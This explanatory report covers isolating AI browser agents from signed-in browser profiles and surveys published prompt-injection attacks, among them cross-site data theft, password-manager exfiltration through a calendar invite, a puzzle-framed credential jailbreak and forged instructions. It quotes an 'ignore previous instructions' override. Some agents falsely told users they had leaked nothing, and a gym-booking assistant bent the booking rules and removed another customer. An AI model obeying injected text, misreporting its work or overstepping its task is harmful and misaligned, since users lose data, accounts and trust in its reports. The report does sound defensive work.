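# Isolating AI agents' browser sessions and the risk of reusing a signed-in profile

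## Browser agents, login sessions and profiles

A browser agent is an AI model that operates a web browser. It reads pages as text or screenshots, and it clicks, types and navigates to carry out a task a person has described in ordinary language, such as filling in a form or copying figures from one site to another. A computer-use agent operates a whole desktop in the same way. Some products put the agent and the person in the same window. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes BrowserOS, Perplexity Comet and ChatGPT Atlas as conventional browsers with an AI assistant in a side panel. Other developers start a separate browser for the agent, often on a machine they delete when the task ends.

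An agent working in a person's everyday browser can use every login open there. These usually include mail, shared documents and a bank, and for an administrator, the systems that run the company. Isolating the agent means giving it its own machine, its own accounts, or both, and each has to be set up separately.

### The agent loop

The model controls the browser only through an intermediary program. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes this program's role in its developer documentation, *Computer use tool*. The program sends the model the user's task and a list of available actions. The model replies with a request for one of them, such as a left click at certain coordinates. The program performs the click and sends back a screenshot, and the model replies with its next request. This "agent loop", as Anthropic calls it, continues until the model returns a written answer instead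 of an action.

OpenAI describes the same exchange in its developer guide to computer use. In one example, the task is to type "penguin" into a search box, and the model returns two actions together, a click at the point 405, 157 followed by the typing. Some set-ups send the text of the page instead of a picture. For its GPT-6 Astra model, OpenAI recommends that the model write a short script for the program to run, so that a single reply can contain loops and many actions. This makes supervision harder than when the model returns one action at a time. Anthropic warns that a batch of actions can complete a multistep operation within one turn, so a program that requires human approval has to request it before each action, not once per reply.

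Because the program performs the actions, whoever runs it also chooses the browser. They can start an empty browser for the agent or connect the agent to one that is already running, with its tabs and logins, which is known as attaching. The logins belong to the browser, not the model, and OpenAI notes that continuing a conversation with the model does not restore a browser session or a login. The same model with the same instructions can therefore do far more damage in a signed-in browser than in an empty one.

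The model keeps a record of what the agent has read, at least for the length of the task. Wang and colleagues call this record the interaction history. It contains the user's instructions and the agent's observations and responses. Data from one page remains in it after the agent moves to the next.

### What a login leaves in the browser

A person who logs in to a site typically gives a password and then a second factor, such as a code from a phone. *Session Management*, part of the digital-identity guidelines of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes how a site can avoid asking for both again at every click. At login, the site issues a secret, which must be at least 64 bits long and come from an approved random generator, and the browser presents that secret from then on. The secret usually travels in a cookie, a small piece of data that the browser stores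 and sends back with each request to the site. The cookie commonly holds only an identifier, which the server uses to look up the session, according to the technical standard *HTTP State Management Mechanism* (Barth, 2011).

Until the session ends, the site accepts this session cookie in place of the password and second factor. MITRE's *Use Alternate Authentication Material* (2020), an entry in a public catalogue of attack techniques, explains that an attacker who copies the cookie into another browser can use the site as the victim, and can bypass some multi-factor checks because the session has already passed them. Sessions can be long; Barth gives two weeks as a reasonable lifetime for a typical session identifier.

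NIST's guidelines set two time limits on a session. The overall limit runs from login regardless of activity. The inactivity limit ends the session after a period without activity, and restarts with each action. An agent's clicks count as the user's activity, so an agent that keeps working can keep a session open after the person has left, until the overall limit expires.

Browser makers have started to make stolen cookies less useful. In April 2024, Google announced a Chrome feature that ties a session to one device. Ackerman, Rubery and Ehinger (2026), in *Protecting Cookies with Device Bound Session Credentials*, reported its public release for Windows users in April 2026. On 28 May, Google said in *Prevent account takeovers with Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)* (2026) that the feature was on by default for users of Google Workspace, its office suite. The feature defends against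 malware that copies the cookie to another machine, but not against an agent in the user's own browser, which is already on the right device and doesn't need to copy the cookie.

Single sign-on lets an employee use one login for many sites. The company runs or rents an identity provider, a service that checks the employee's password and second factor once. When the employee opens another site that the company has connected, the identity provider sends that site what NIST calls an assertion, a verifiable statement about who the user is, and the site uses it to open its own session. The sessions then run independently. If the payroll site's session expires while the identity provider's is still active, the identity provider can issue a new assertion, and the employee, or an agent in the same browser, may get back into payroll without typing anything. Clearing the cookies of a single sensitive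 site may therefore not keep an agent out of it.

All of this sits in the browser profile, the directory where a browser keeps one user's data. Mozilla's *Profiles, Shmofiles* lists cookies, saved passwords, extensions, history, bookmarks and settings among the data in a Firefox profile. *User Data Directory*, from Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, describes a Chrome profile as a folder, often named "Default", inside a larger user data directory. On most platforms, a developer can start Chrome with a different user data directory by adding one option to the command. If that directory is new and empty, the browser starts with no logins. A signed-in profile is one that holds live sessions for a person's accounts.

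### Text that acts as an instruction

A browser agent reads pages written by strangers, and it cannot reliably tell their text apart from its user's instructions. Prompt injection is text in a page, message or file that the model treats as an instruction from its user. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a user asks the agent to post a polite comment on a software bug report, but an outsider has written in the report that the reader should ignore previous instructions and click a link.

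The weakness comes from how language models work. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C compares it with SQL injection, in which a visitor types database commands into a web form. Programmers solved SQL injection by sending commands and data to the database separately. A language model has no such separation, because it takes in a single run of text and predicts what comes next. David C concludes that there may never be a complete fix. That conclusion rests on the design of the models, not on measurements, and developers have made attacks harder. Anthropic trains its models to resist injections and runs classifiers over screenshots to catch them. But it also states that Claude will sometimes follow commands in web content against the user's instructions, and that its other precautions remain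 important even with the classifiers on.

The same-origin policy is a long-standing browser rule that keeps hostile pages away from private ones. A page's origin is its scheme (http or https), host name and port number, and a script on a page from one origin may not read data from a page of another. All three parts must match exactly for two pages to share an origin. Pages at http://example.com and http://www.example.com have different origins because their host names differ. The policy stops a recipe site open in one tab from reading the webmail open in the next.

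An agent can carry data from one site to another without breaking the same-origin policy, because the policy restricts scripts and the agent doesn't need a script to move the data. It can read a user's webmail, keep the contents in its interaction history, then open a recipe site and type them into a comment box. This can happen without an attacker. Wang and colleagues describe a page that displays a second site in a frame. When the user asks for a summary of the page in a text box, the agent summarises everything visible, and the second site's data ends up on the first.

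### Authority and the confused deputy

When the agent presses a button, the browser attaches the session cookie to the request, regardless of why the agent pressed it. Computer scientists call this ambient authority. Miller, Yee and Shapiro, in *Capability Myths Demolished*, define it as authority that is "exercised, but not selected, by its user", and compare it to a world of doors without keys, where a door opens automatically for anyone entitled to pass. Barth's cookie standard applies the term to cookies. An agent sent to read one invoice in an accounting system therefore also has permission to pay it if its user does, and the browser supplies that permission automatically.

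Ambient authority leads to a problem named in 1988 by Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, which tells a "nearly true" story from the computing company Tymshare. A compiler there, a program that translates source code, had permission to write files in its own directory so that it could keep usage statistics. It also let users name a file for debugging output. The company's billing records were in the same directory. When a user named the billing file, the operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

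Hardy could not find a faulty line of code. The compiler had both its own permissions and those of the user who ran it, and it could not indicate which it was using for which purpose. Filtering file names would not have helped for long, because the directory held other sensitive files and some users had a legitimate reason to write there. Hardy preferred to give the program a token that both names a file and grants access to it, so that users could only have the compiler write to files they had the right to change.

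Browsers have long been vulnerable to confused deputy attacks. A hostile site can cause a visitor's browser to send a request to the visitor's bank, and the browser adds the bank's cookie to it. Sites defend themselves by checking that a request came from their own form. Hossen (2026), in *The Agent Clicks Approve*, explains that this defence fails with an agent because the agent submits the genuine form on the genuine site, so the request passes the check. The agent acts with the authority of the user's session, but whoever wrote the page it was reading decides how that authority is used. If that page directs the agent to a screen where an outside application requests access to the user's account, and the agent presses "Approve", the site records this as the user's approval.

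David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies. A programmer can fix an ordinary confused deputy, as the bank did. For a language model, David C recommends planning for failure by assuming that an attacker may gain direct use of every tool the model can call, and by relying on ordinary software to restrict what those tools do.

This is close to the older principle of least privilege. As Miller and colleagues word it, every entity should operate with the minimal set of privileges that its task requires. A browser agent that reads invoices would therefore use an account that can open invoices but not pay them. David C also reports a stricter version, from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, in which a model processing someone's text should have no more privileges than that person has. An agent that reads public web pages would then have almost no privileges.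 Most users would not accept that restriction, but it shows how far the usual arrangement is from safe.

### The machine boundary and the account boundary

A machine boundary and an account boundary limit what a browser agent can do. The machine boundary determines which files, processes and networks the agent can reach. Developers usually build it from a container, which gives a group of processes a restricted view of the computer they run on, or from a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. They often add an outbound allowlist, which lets the environment connect only to named destinations. The account boundary determines what websites let the agent do. It consists of the accounts the agent's browser is logged in to and their permissions.

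Suppose a company runs an agent in a perfect virtual machine. Software inside it cannot escape or see anything on the employee's laptop, and the company deletes the machine every evening. The agent sorts customer enquiries, so someone has logged its browser in to the company's real email.

The virtual machine now protects the laptop but not the mailbox. Hossen observes that each request from an agent in a signed-in browser carries the user's authentication, so the web application receives a valid session. The mail server has no information about the virtual machine, and would normally accept a valid session even if it did. A customer's message with an injected instruction could lead the agent to forward a contract, delete a folder, or write to a supplier in the company's name. The agent could also open password-reset messages that other services send to that address, and so gain access to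 accounts it was never given. An allowlist helps little because the mail site has to be on it for the agent to work, and the agent can send data out by mail.

Deleting the machine in the evening does not recall sent messages or undo any of the other changes, because they are on the mail provider's servers. Hossen similarly notes that if an agent approves an outside application's access to an account, or registers an address where a service will send the account's events, the effect persists after the agent's session ends.

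The reverse arrangement, a restricted account without a machine boundary, is also risky. If an agent with a harmless test mailbox runs on an employee's everyday laptop and can operate the desktop or run commands, it may be able to open the employee's normal browser and use every account signed in there. Restricting the agent's account is effective only while a machine boundary keeps the agent away from other people's sessions.

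### What Anthropic and OpenAI advise

Both companies publish precautions for developers. Anthropic's documentation, as it stood on 23 October 2026, gave four:

1. Run the agent in a dedicated virtual machine or container with minimal privileges.
2. Avoid giving the model sensitive data, such as account login information.
3. Limit internet access to an allowlist of domains.
4. Have a human confirm decisions with meaningful consequences in the real world, and anything that requires consent, such as a payment or the acceptance of terms of service.

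On 27 November 2026, OpenAI's guide had a "Run safely" list that covered many of the same points. It asks for an isolated browser or virtual machine, an allowlist of both sites and actions, and no more access than the task needs. The guide says developers should treat text on the screen as untrusted, so that nothing in a page can grant a permission. Users should keep control of purchases, destructive changes and data transmission, which OpenAI says includes typing sensitive information into a form. The last item asks for limits on steps, time or cost, a way to cancel the run, and a check of the actual result, since the model's closing message may be wrong about it. Elsewhere, the guide recommends a fresh browser profile or an isolated desktop.

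The two lists give specific, consistent advice on the machine boundary but less detail on accounts. Anthropic's second precaution amounts to having no logins at all, which works for an agent that compares prices on public pages but not for one that sorts company mail. OpenAI's "what the task needs" allows a login, but the developer must work out which one. Neither list mentions creating a separate account for the agent.

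## What an agent can reach from an administrator's browser profile

Before choosing a login for an agent, an administrator should check what the agent could reach through the browser profile already on the computer. This usually includes much more than the sites open on the screen.

### An inventory of the profile

Chromium explains that Chrome's version page shows the profile folder's location under "Profile Path". The files in it are hard to read directly, so it is quicker to go through the browser's settings for saved passwords, extensions and site data, and then the identity provider's page of connected applications.

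An agent may be able to use an item in the profile, read it, or both. If it can only use a login, it loses that access when the session ends. A password it has read remains usable afterwards, and the agent can also repeat it in a message.

| Item in the profile | Can the agent use it? | Can the agent read it? |
|---|---|---|
| Session cookies and tokens | Yes, automatically | Only with a tool that exposes the browser's storage |
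| Saved passwords and autofill | Yes, by filling in a login form | Not usually from the password store, but sometimes from the form |
| Unlocked password-manager extension | Yes | Yes, if it can open the extension's window |
| Other extensions | Yes, if it can reach their controls | Whatever they display |
| Open tabs | Yes | Yes |
| Client certificates | Yes | Normally not the private key |
| Synced data | Yes | Yes |

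An agent told never to type a password can still use a site where the administrator is already signed in, because the browser sends the session cookies automatically. An agent that only clicks and looks at screenshots normally can't read the values of those cookies. But many developers control the browser through its debugging interface, which can return the cookies of every site, and an agent that can send its own commands to that interface could copy them. Some sites also keep tokens in page storage, which a script running on the page can read.

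An agent may still be able to get into a site after the administrator logs out of it. *Mind the Web* (2025), a study of the security of agents that use websites, reports that agents running as browser extensions cannot read the stored password database directly but can log in through autofill. The agent may also be able to read the autofilled password, because many login forms have a button that shows it, and the agent's next screenshot would include it.

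An unlocked password manager often contains secrets that the browser's own password store does not, such as a team's shared passwords, recovery codes, and the generator for second-factor codes. An agent that controls the desktop can open the extension's window and read them. An agent confined to web pages may be unable to open that window, but it could still use the manager's website if the administrator is signed in there. Locking the password manager before the agent starts prevents both, if the agent cannot unlock it again.

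Other extensions have their own permissions, and an agent that can click their buttons can use those permissions. The agent may also be able to add an extension. *AuthorityLens* (2026), an analysis of agents' authority, lists this among the things an agent might do with a browser, along with installing a cookie, uploading a local file and reading a protected value from a signed-in page. An extension with permission to read every page can also read whatever the agent opens.

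The agent can read and act on open tabs, which may show a customer's record or a half-finished form. What it reads on one site can affect what it does on another. In *AgentTell* (2026), agents saw on one site that the user belonged to an organisation, then registered the user for an event on another. In 90.3% of sessions, they chose the registration route that matched the organisation, although the user had asked them to withhold that information.

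A client certificate identifies a person or computer to a site. The browser proves it has access to a matching private key, which usually sits in the operating system or on a smart card. An agent can use the certificate by visiting the site, unless the card requires a PIN, but it normally can't copy the key.

If an administrator is signed in to the browser itself, the profile may also contain passwords, bookmarks and history synced from their other devices. The history can reveal the addresses of internal systems. Syncing works in both directions, so an extension the agent adds may appear on the administrator's other computers.

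### What admin consoles add

An agent with an ordinary employee's sessions can read and change that employee's work, but with an administrator's sessions it can also change who has access to the company's systems. Microsoft's guide to privileged access distinguishes the workload plane, where a company does its daily work, from the control plane, where it manages identities and security settings. An intruder in the control plane can switch off the controls meant to detect the intrusion. *Protecting how you administer cloud services*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, likewise warns that administrators are "trusted enough to overcome security controls".

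An admin console is the website where an administrator manages a service. Several ordinary actions there can leave access that continues after the administrator signs out:

- Creating a user. The new account has its own password and second factor, so ending the administrator's session does not affect it.
- Resetting a second factor. The console removes a colleague's phone from the account so that someone can register another. Together with a password reset, this gives control of the colleague's account.
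- Issuing an access key, a string that a program presents instead of logging in. Services often display a new key on the page, where the agent can read it, and the key may work for months.
- Approving an application's permissions. The application receives a token of its own. In some office suites, an administrator can approve an application for every employee at once.

Any one of these actions is enough to turn a short session into lasting access. In all 73 of Hossen's attack runs without defenses, injected text led agents to approve an application or register an address to receive account events. The server did not require a second factor.

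Some consoles are more dangerous than others. The UK Department for Work and Pensions' *Privileged User Access* (2026), a security standard for the department and its suppliers, divides privileged access into four tiers. Tier 0 is the root of trust, such as the cloud account that manages the privileges of all other accounts. Tier 1 covers highly privileged work on critical systems by people who cannot give others the same level of access. Tier 2 covers a small number of components, and tier 3 covers a limited set of functions, such as password resets by a support worker.

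The tiers show which sessions in the inventory need attention first, starting with tier 0. A tier 3 session can still be dangerous if the company has configured its permissions badly. The department requires technical controls that stop lower-tier accounts from resetting the credentials of higher-tier ones. Without those controls, an agent in a help-desk console could reset a senior administrator's password and second factor, then log in as that person.

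### Whose name is in the logs

A web service normally logs which account made each request. When the agent works in the administrator's profile, the service logs the administrator's account, and the request comes from the administrator's usual computer and network. An alert for unusual logins is unlikely to go off because there is no new login. If the agent creates a user, the log entry looks the same as if the administrator had done so.

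An investigator then has to work out which entries came from the administrator and which from the agent. This is especially difficult if the administrator was working in another tab at the time. The administrator may also have to explain a deletion they never saw.

Even an agent with its own identity can produce misleading logs. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which six security agencies from five countries co-wrote, describes a hypothetical procurement agent with broad access to finance, email and contracts. An intruder uses the agent to change contracts and approve payments. The company trusts the agent's identity, so the audit logs look legitimate and the company takes longer to detect the intrusion. If the agent used an administrator's signed-in profile instead, the service's log would not even show that an agent was involved.

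The program that performs the agent's clicks can keep its own log, and an investigator can compare the times in the two logs. The agent's closing message is a poor substitute for a log because it can be false. In 34.5% of the sessions in which *AgentTell* found a leak, the agent falsely assured the user that it had disclosed no personal or account information. Hossen found two runs in which the agent reported an approval that the server had rejected.

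The agencies recommend that developers give each agent a distinct identity with its own keys or certificates. The Department for Work and Pensions similarly requires anyone using agentic AI under its standard to use a tool it has approved, and that use must be traceable to both a named user and a unique agent ID. When an agent runs in an administrator's profile, the service's logs link its actions to the administrator but not to a unique agent ID.

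### An example with 12 sessions

In this invented example, an administrator's profile has 12 live sessions: three admin consoles, eight ordinary applications such as mail and a ticketing system, and an identity provider that opens another 60 applications through single sign-on. The alternative is an agent account that can read one invoicing system, in a browser with no other logins.

An agent in the administrator's profile can reach 3 + 8 + 60 = 71 applications. Counting only the live sessions would give 12 and miss most of these applications.

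An action is irreversible if nobody at the company can fully undo it, such as emailing a customer or permanently deleting a record. Suppose each of the three consoles offers six kinds of irreversible action and each of the eight ordinary applications offers two. Suppose also that 40 of the 60 applications behind the identity provider offer two each, and that the administrator can only read the other 20. The total is (3 × 6) + (8 × 2) + (40 × 2) = 114 kinds of irreversible action.

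| | Administrator's profile | Agent account |
|---|---|---|
| Live sessions | 12 | 1 |
| Applications within reach | 71 | 1 |
| Admin consoles within reach | 3 | 0 |
| Kinds of irreversible action | 114 | 0 |

The zero applies only to actions inside the invoicing system. If the agent can open other sites, it could still disclose an invoice to an outsider, and nobody could undo the disclosure.

The total also counts every action equally. Signing out of the identity provider would remove 80 of the 114 actions, and signing out of the consoles would remove only 18. But the consoles are more dangerous because an agent can use them to gain more access. If the company has 200 applications, an agent in the user-management console could assign the administrator to the ones the account can't already open, or create a new user with access to all of them. The administrator should sign out of both before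 letting an agent use the profile, and should check that the agent cannot use autofill to sign back in.

### Advice from before browser agents

Security agencies told administrators to keep privileged accounts away from the web long before browser agents existed. An older UK government guide advises against using such accounts for external email or internet browsing, and says administrators should also have normal accounts. According to the Australian Signals Directorate's *Secure Administration* (2015), one reason is that an intruder who takes over a privileged account can more easily spread malware to many workstations and servers, making the damage harder to repair.

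NCSC's *Security architecture anti-patterns*, from May 2019, uses the term "browse-up" for the mistake of managing a system from a device less trustworthy than the system itself. NCSC counts any device used to browse the web or read external email as untrusted. Connecting through an intermediate server, or jump box, does not solve the problem. The server can record commands but cannot establish that they came from the administrator, because malware on the device can take over the session and add its own, even after a two-factor login.

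NCSC recommends "browse-down" instead. The administrator keeps a clean device for managing systems and does riskier work in a separate environment, such as a virtual machine on that device or a remote computer. If a hostile page compromises the separate environment, the attacker still has no administrative access. A browser agent therefore belongs in the separate environment, with the admin consoles outside it.

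Microsoft sells companies the software to build such a device, which it calls a privileged access workstation. Its *Securing devices as part of the privileged access story* describes three levels of security. Users at the two lower levels may browse the web and use office software. The workstation, at the highest level, blocks every web address not on an approved list and has no email, because email and general browsing are the most common routes for phishing. Administrators need a separate account and computer for everyday work. Microsoft concedes that this is inconvenient, but considers it necessary for people whose accounts could be used to damage most of an organisation's resources.

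A company can enforce the rule rather than rely on administrators to remember it. In its deployment instructions, Microsoft recommends blocking privileged users from cloud management portals unless they connect from one of these workstations. An agent running in an administrator's everyday profile then cannot open those portals, even if the administrator's password is stored there.

This advice was a response to malware and phishing, but it applies even more strongly to agents. Prompt injection only has to influence the model, whereas malware has to get past the browser's defences and phishing has to fool a person. Even a fully updated computer with no malware is therefore exposed.

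Moving the agent onto the privileged workstation would not solve the problem. Microsoft allows a browser there for a small number of known administrative sites, which it distinguishes from general browsing. That distinction is reasonable for a person, but those sites can display text from outsiders that an agent could treat as an instruction, such as the name of an application requesting access or the contents of a support ticket.

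### "The administrator could do it anyway"

An administrator might object that the agent has no permissions beyond their own. The company already trusts them with consoles where they can delete users and issue keys, even though they make mistakes and sometimes fall for phishing.

The objection is correct about permissions, and it is fairly strong when the administrator watches every step and the agent reads only text the administrator wrote. But people usually want an agent to read material from elsewhere and work without constant attention, and both make the same permissions more dangerous.

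An administrator who reads "approve this application" in a stranger's document might ask why, while a model may simply follow the instruction. David C advises that a system may not be a good use of a language model if its security cannot tolerate the risk that remains after mitigation. A tier 0 console probably falls into that category.

Speed also makes errors harder to catch. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agents' processes can outpace human monitoring. At one action every three seconds, an agent would take 200 actions in ten minutes, and it could do more by running a script. It could change every account in a department during an administrator's short break.

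When an agent runs unattended, nobody is there to notice an unexpected screen, and the agent may try again where a person would stop and ask. In 70 of Hossen's attack runs, the server rejected all 103 unauthorised requests that the agents sent, but a console that accepted the administrator's session would normally have accepted the first one.

The company also granted the permissions for a purpose. Under the Department for Work and Pensions' standard, people with privileged access must pass background checks, accept responsibility for how they use it, and receive training. They must not use a privileged account for routine tasks such as checking the status of a batch job. The department's approval covers a particular person doing particular work, and doesn't extend to software that the person starts in the same browser.

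An agent can depart from its purpose even when no attacker is involved. In a notice of 11 August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) described a news report about an AI assistant that was booking gym classes. The assistant made changes that let it book further ahead than the rules allowed, and removed another customer from a waiting list. The user had not explicitly approved this, and the assistant could not reverse the removal. An agent using an administrator's profile would have many more ways to finish a task by changing something that belongs to someone else.

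### How far re-authentication helps

Some sites ask for the password or second factor again before a sensitive action, even during a valid session. The UK Ministry of Justice's *Privileged Account Management Guide* calls for multi-factor authentication when a privileged user changes a registered email address or adds another administrator. It also suggests a new prompt when someone tries to delete or modify data.

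Requiring the administrator to authenticate again can stop an agent from completing the action alone, provided that the agent can't reach the second factor. A password prompt is weak because the browser may fill in the password automatically. A six-digit code is no better if the unlocked password manager generates it. An agent in the browser cannot press the button on a physical security key. The Department for Work and Pensions requires a phishing-resistant factor on a separate device for privileged functions.

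The administrator can still approve a second-factor prompt for the wrong reason. Someone who has asked an agent to do administrative work expects prompts, and the prompt may not show which user or permission it concerns. The agent may also encourage approval. When Hossen's server blocked an injected request to approve an application, the agent's final answer listed the approval as a next step for the user in 49 of 53 runs. A user who followed that advice would complete the attack with a valid second factor.

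Many services do not require another identity check for some minutes after a successful one, so an agent in the same browser can act during that period. An administrator who confirms one legitimate change may therefore let the agent make other changes without confirmation.

Re-authentication also covers only the actions that the service's designers chose. A console may require a security key to create an administrator but let anyone with a live session export the list of employees. In the example above, prompts on the three consoles would cover at most 18 of the 114 kinds of irreversible action. Those would be the right 18 to cover first, but the agent could still take the other 96 without a prompt.

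The Department for Work and Pensions requires two or more people with privileged access for the most critical operations. In one arrangement, the first administrator enables an operation and only the second can carry it out. An agent with one administrator's session then cannot complete the operation, even if that administrator approves every prompt. This protection works only if the second person checks the request independently and the agent cannot access that person's session.

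## Attacks and accidents in signed-in agent browsers

Since late 2025, university researchers and security companies have repeatedly made signed-in browser agents act against their users. They used test pages and their own accounts, so their results show what an attacker could do but not how often attackers do it. In most of the tests, text on a page misled the model. In others, the attacker bypassed the model's judgement and sent commands to the agent's software as if they came from the user. Coding agents have also damaged live systems with no attacker involved.

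### Data theft between sites

An agent can carry data between sites that the same-origin policy keeps apart. In *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) at the University of Washington tested whether seven products allow this: Brave Leo AI, ChatGPT Atlas, Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome, Edge with Copilot, Firefox's AI Mode and Perplexity Comet. They tested the latest stable version of each by hand in late January and early February 2026.

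An attack on ChatGPT Atlas in Agent Mode succeeded in stealing private data. The attacker's page displayed a second site in a frame and contained an injected instruction. The user asked only for a summary of the page, but the agent submitted the second site's private content to the attacker through a form.

Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Comet met the preconditions for the same attack, but the researchers did not carry it out on them. Their agents could read across sites as the attack requires, so a successful prompt injection would make the theft possible. The researchers say that the same-origin policy in such browsers is only as strong as the agent's defences against prompt injection. They also found agents that could read masked input, such as a password shown as dots.

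This version of the attack works only if the second site allows other pages to display it in a frame and its cookies work inside that frame. A bank whose site blocks framing is therefore safe from it. But a hostile advert in a frame can also use the attack to take data from the page around it.

Brave, Edge and Firefox had stronger security because their agents could do less. The most restrictive products give the model limited information about a page in a fixed format, while most of the least restrictive let it operate the browser much as a person would. Roesner and Kohlbrenner particularly caution against Claude for Chrome, which runs as an extension and can insert scripts into pages. Someone who only wants summaries can avoid much of this risk by choosing a product that cannot click or type.

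The researchers gave every vendor more than 60 days' notice. Brave, Google and Microsoft sent responses that the researchers called thoughtful. OpenAI declined the report because it did not include a full end-to-end prompt injection attack. Anthropic had not replied by publication. The researchers list Firefox both as declining and as not replying, so its answer is unclear.

In January, the security firm Trail of Bits had similarly blamed inadequate isolation of the agents that developers had added to existing browsers. Its *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) describes attacks on several agentic browsers, with results ranging from spreading false information to leaking data across sites.

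### A password manager opened by a calendar invitation

An unlocked password manager is among the most valuable things in a signed-in profile. Zenity Labs' *PerplexedBrowser* describes an attack that reached one, 1Password, through Perplexity's Comet browser. In the test, the user was signed in to 1Password and had its extension unlocked. Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, chose this target after Perplexity announced a partnership with 1Password in September 2025.

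The attacker only had to send a calendar invitation with instructions hidden below the meeting details. When the user asked Comet to handle the meeting, the agent went to the 1Password website, revealed a stored password and sent it to a server that Zenity controlled. The agent worked in the background while the user looked at the calendar, then reported that the task was complete. In a second version, the agent took over the 1Password account by changing the account password and sending out the Secret Key, a code 1Password requires to sign in on a new device.

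Neither attack needed a software bug. The Secret Key protects well against a thief on another computer, but the agent was already on the user's computer, where the extension signed it in. In the configuration Zenity tested, the extension stayed unlocked for up to eight hours by default and logged in to the 1Password website automatically.

A second factor on the 1Password account would have stopped the attacker from logging in after the takeover, and single sign-on would have stopped the agent from changing the password without an administrator's approval. Neither would have prevented the first attack, because the vault was already open and the agent only had to read it.

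Zenity reported the attacks to both companies on 3 November 2025. 1Password concluded three weeks later that its product had no vulnerability. It nevertheless published an advisory on 30 January 2026 and introduced settings that turn off automatic sign-in to its website and make the extension ask before filling in a password. On 13 February, Perplexity introduced better injection detection, stricter confirmation before sensitive actions, and a setting that bars the agent from chosen sites.

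Zenity considers the last of these the strongest because it works regardless of what the model has read. It would have prevented the whole attack if the user had applied it to 1Password. However, when Zenity published its report, this setting and both of 1Password's were still off by default, so anyone who hadn't changed them had to rely on Perplexity's improved detection and confirmation prompts.

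Zenity later extended the work to other products, demonstrating attacks on Claude in Chrome, Gemini in Chrome, Comet, ChatGPT Atlas and Copilot in Edge at the Black Hat security conference in August 2026. According to Notebookcheck's *Claude, Gemini, Comet*, an email, a calendar invitation or a link under a social media post was enough for an attack, and the victim did not have to click anything.

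The agents were working in sessions signed in to services such as Gmail, Slack and Amazon. According to PointGuard AI's *PleaseFix Hijacks Agentic Browsers Without User Approval*, a summary from another security vendor, the agents sent phishing messages, shared files, extracted data from email and intercepted account resets. Zenity began reporting the individual flaws to vendors in late 2025 and early 2026, so some of the demonstrations may not work on current versions.

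### A puzzle that rewarded wrong answers

Developers train their models to refuse tasks such as stealing credentials. LayerX, a browser-security company, tested whether an agent would still refuse if it treated its situation as fictional. The company published the results in June 2026 under the name BioShocking, after a video game whose hero lives in a false reality.

LayerX tested five browsers (ChatGPT Atlas, Comet, Fellou, Genspark and Sigma) and Anthropic's Claude extension for Chrome. It asked each agent to solve a puzzle, on a web page it had built, that rewarded deliberately wrong answers. In the last stage, the agent had to copy login credentials from the user's work repository on GitHub, a site where programmers store code. All six agents copied the credentials and passed them on.

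The credentials were in a harmless text file that LayerX had created for the test. The attack also requires the user to open the page and ask the agent to play. LayerX does not give a success rate, so the result shows only that each agent could fail in this way.

LayerX reported the problem to the vendors between October 2025 and January 2026. LayerX says that OpenAI fixed it in Atlas, Anthropic attempted a patch that failed, Perplexity closed the report without acting, and the makers of Fellou, Genspark and Sigma did not respond. Mascellino (2026) repeated this account on 24 June in *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* and had contacted the vendors, but did not include any replies.

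The company recommends that browsers ask for confirmation before an agent reads from a signed-in account. It advises users to decide what the agent should be able to see, and to revoke that access when the agent has finished.

### Attacks that bypass the model's judgement

Even a model that never followed injected text would be unsafe if an attacker could send it instructions in the user's name. Lee, Keum and colleagues studied two open-source browsers, BrowserOS and Vibe, and seven agent extensions for Chrome. In *Site Isolation is Dead*, a paper at the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, they found that an attacker could do this in most of the nine products.

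Site isolation is a browser defence that reinforces the same-origin policy. The browser runs each site in a separate process, so an attacker who takes over a hostile page's process still can't read other sites' data. Reading it normally requires a second flaw that lets the attacker break out of the process, and such flaws are hard to find.

With an agent, an attacker may not need the second flaw. Each product in the study has a trusted component that receives the user's instructions and can act on many sites. That component accepted messages from the processes that display web pages without checking who sent them. An attacker who controlled one page's process could therefore forge an instruction that the agent treated as the user's own.

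The attacker must still first exploit a flaw that lets them take over a page's process. Lee and colleagues report that Chrome had at least one such vulnerability every two months on average from January 2023 to December 2025. They ran their tests on an older version of Chromium with known flaws.

Eight of the nine products carried out forged instructions. The ninth, WebPilot, only reads and summarises pages. Nanobrowser, Eko and BrowserOS would also click and type on other sites. In one demonstration, BrowserOS opened a test copy of a conference-submission site where the user was signed in and sent the abstract of an unpublished paper to the attacker. In another, Nanobrowser sent a phishing email from the user's Gmail account, using the user's past conversations with the agent to make it convincing. A separate attack read the agents' stored data and, in seven of the nine products, obtained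 the secret key for the user's AI service.

Updating the browser fixes the known flaws, and vendors can block the forged instructions by checking each message's origin. BrowserOS had addressed the reported issues when the paper appeared, and the researchers were waiting for the other vendors to respond. But BrowserOS had also moved its agent to a small server on the user's computer, and the researchers found that a hostile web page could send instructions to that server without exploiting any browser flaw.

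A malicious extension is an easier starting point because users install extensions themselves. *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants Across Chrome, Comet, Edge, Opera Neon* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes BragJack, an attack that the company Forever Security published in September 2026. It affected five products whose assistants accept commands from a trusted page on the vendor's website. Extensions can change web pages but are not supposed to control the browser. The researchers' extension changed the trusted page and used it to send commands to the assistant. It needed only two common permissions, one of which ad blockers also use.

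| Product | Could the extension control the agent? | Could it read local files? | Bounty paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini in Chrome | No | Yes | $7,000 |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | Yes | $7,000 |
| Microsoft Edge | Yes | No | $5,000 |
| Opera Neon | Yes | No | $900 |
| Claude in Chrome | Yes | No | $600 |

In Chrome, the extension could also turn on the camera and microphone. Google fixed that flaw in early January 2026, and Microsoft fixed the one in Edge on 2 July. The US cybersecurity agency CISA rated the Chrome flaw 8.8 out of 10, while the Edge flaw received 4.2. The evidence for the other three products is Forever Security's own account, including its statement that their vendors paid bounties.

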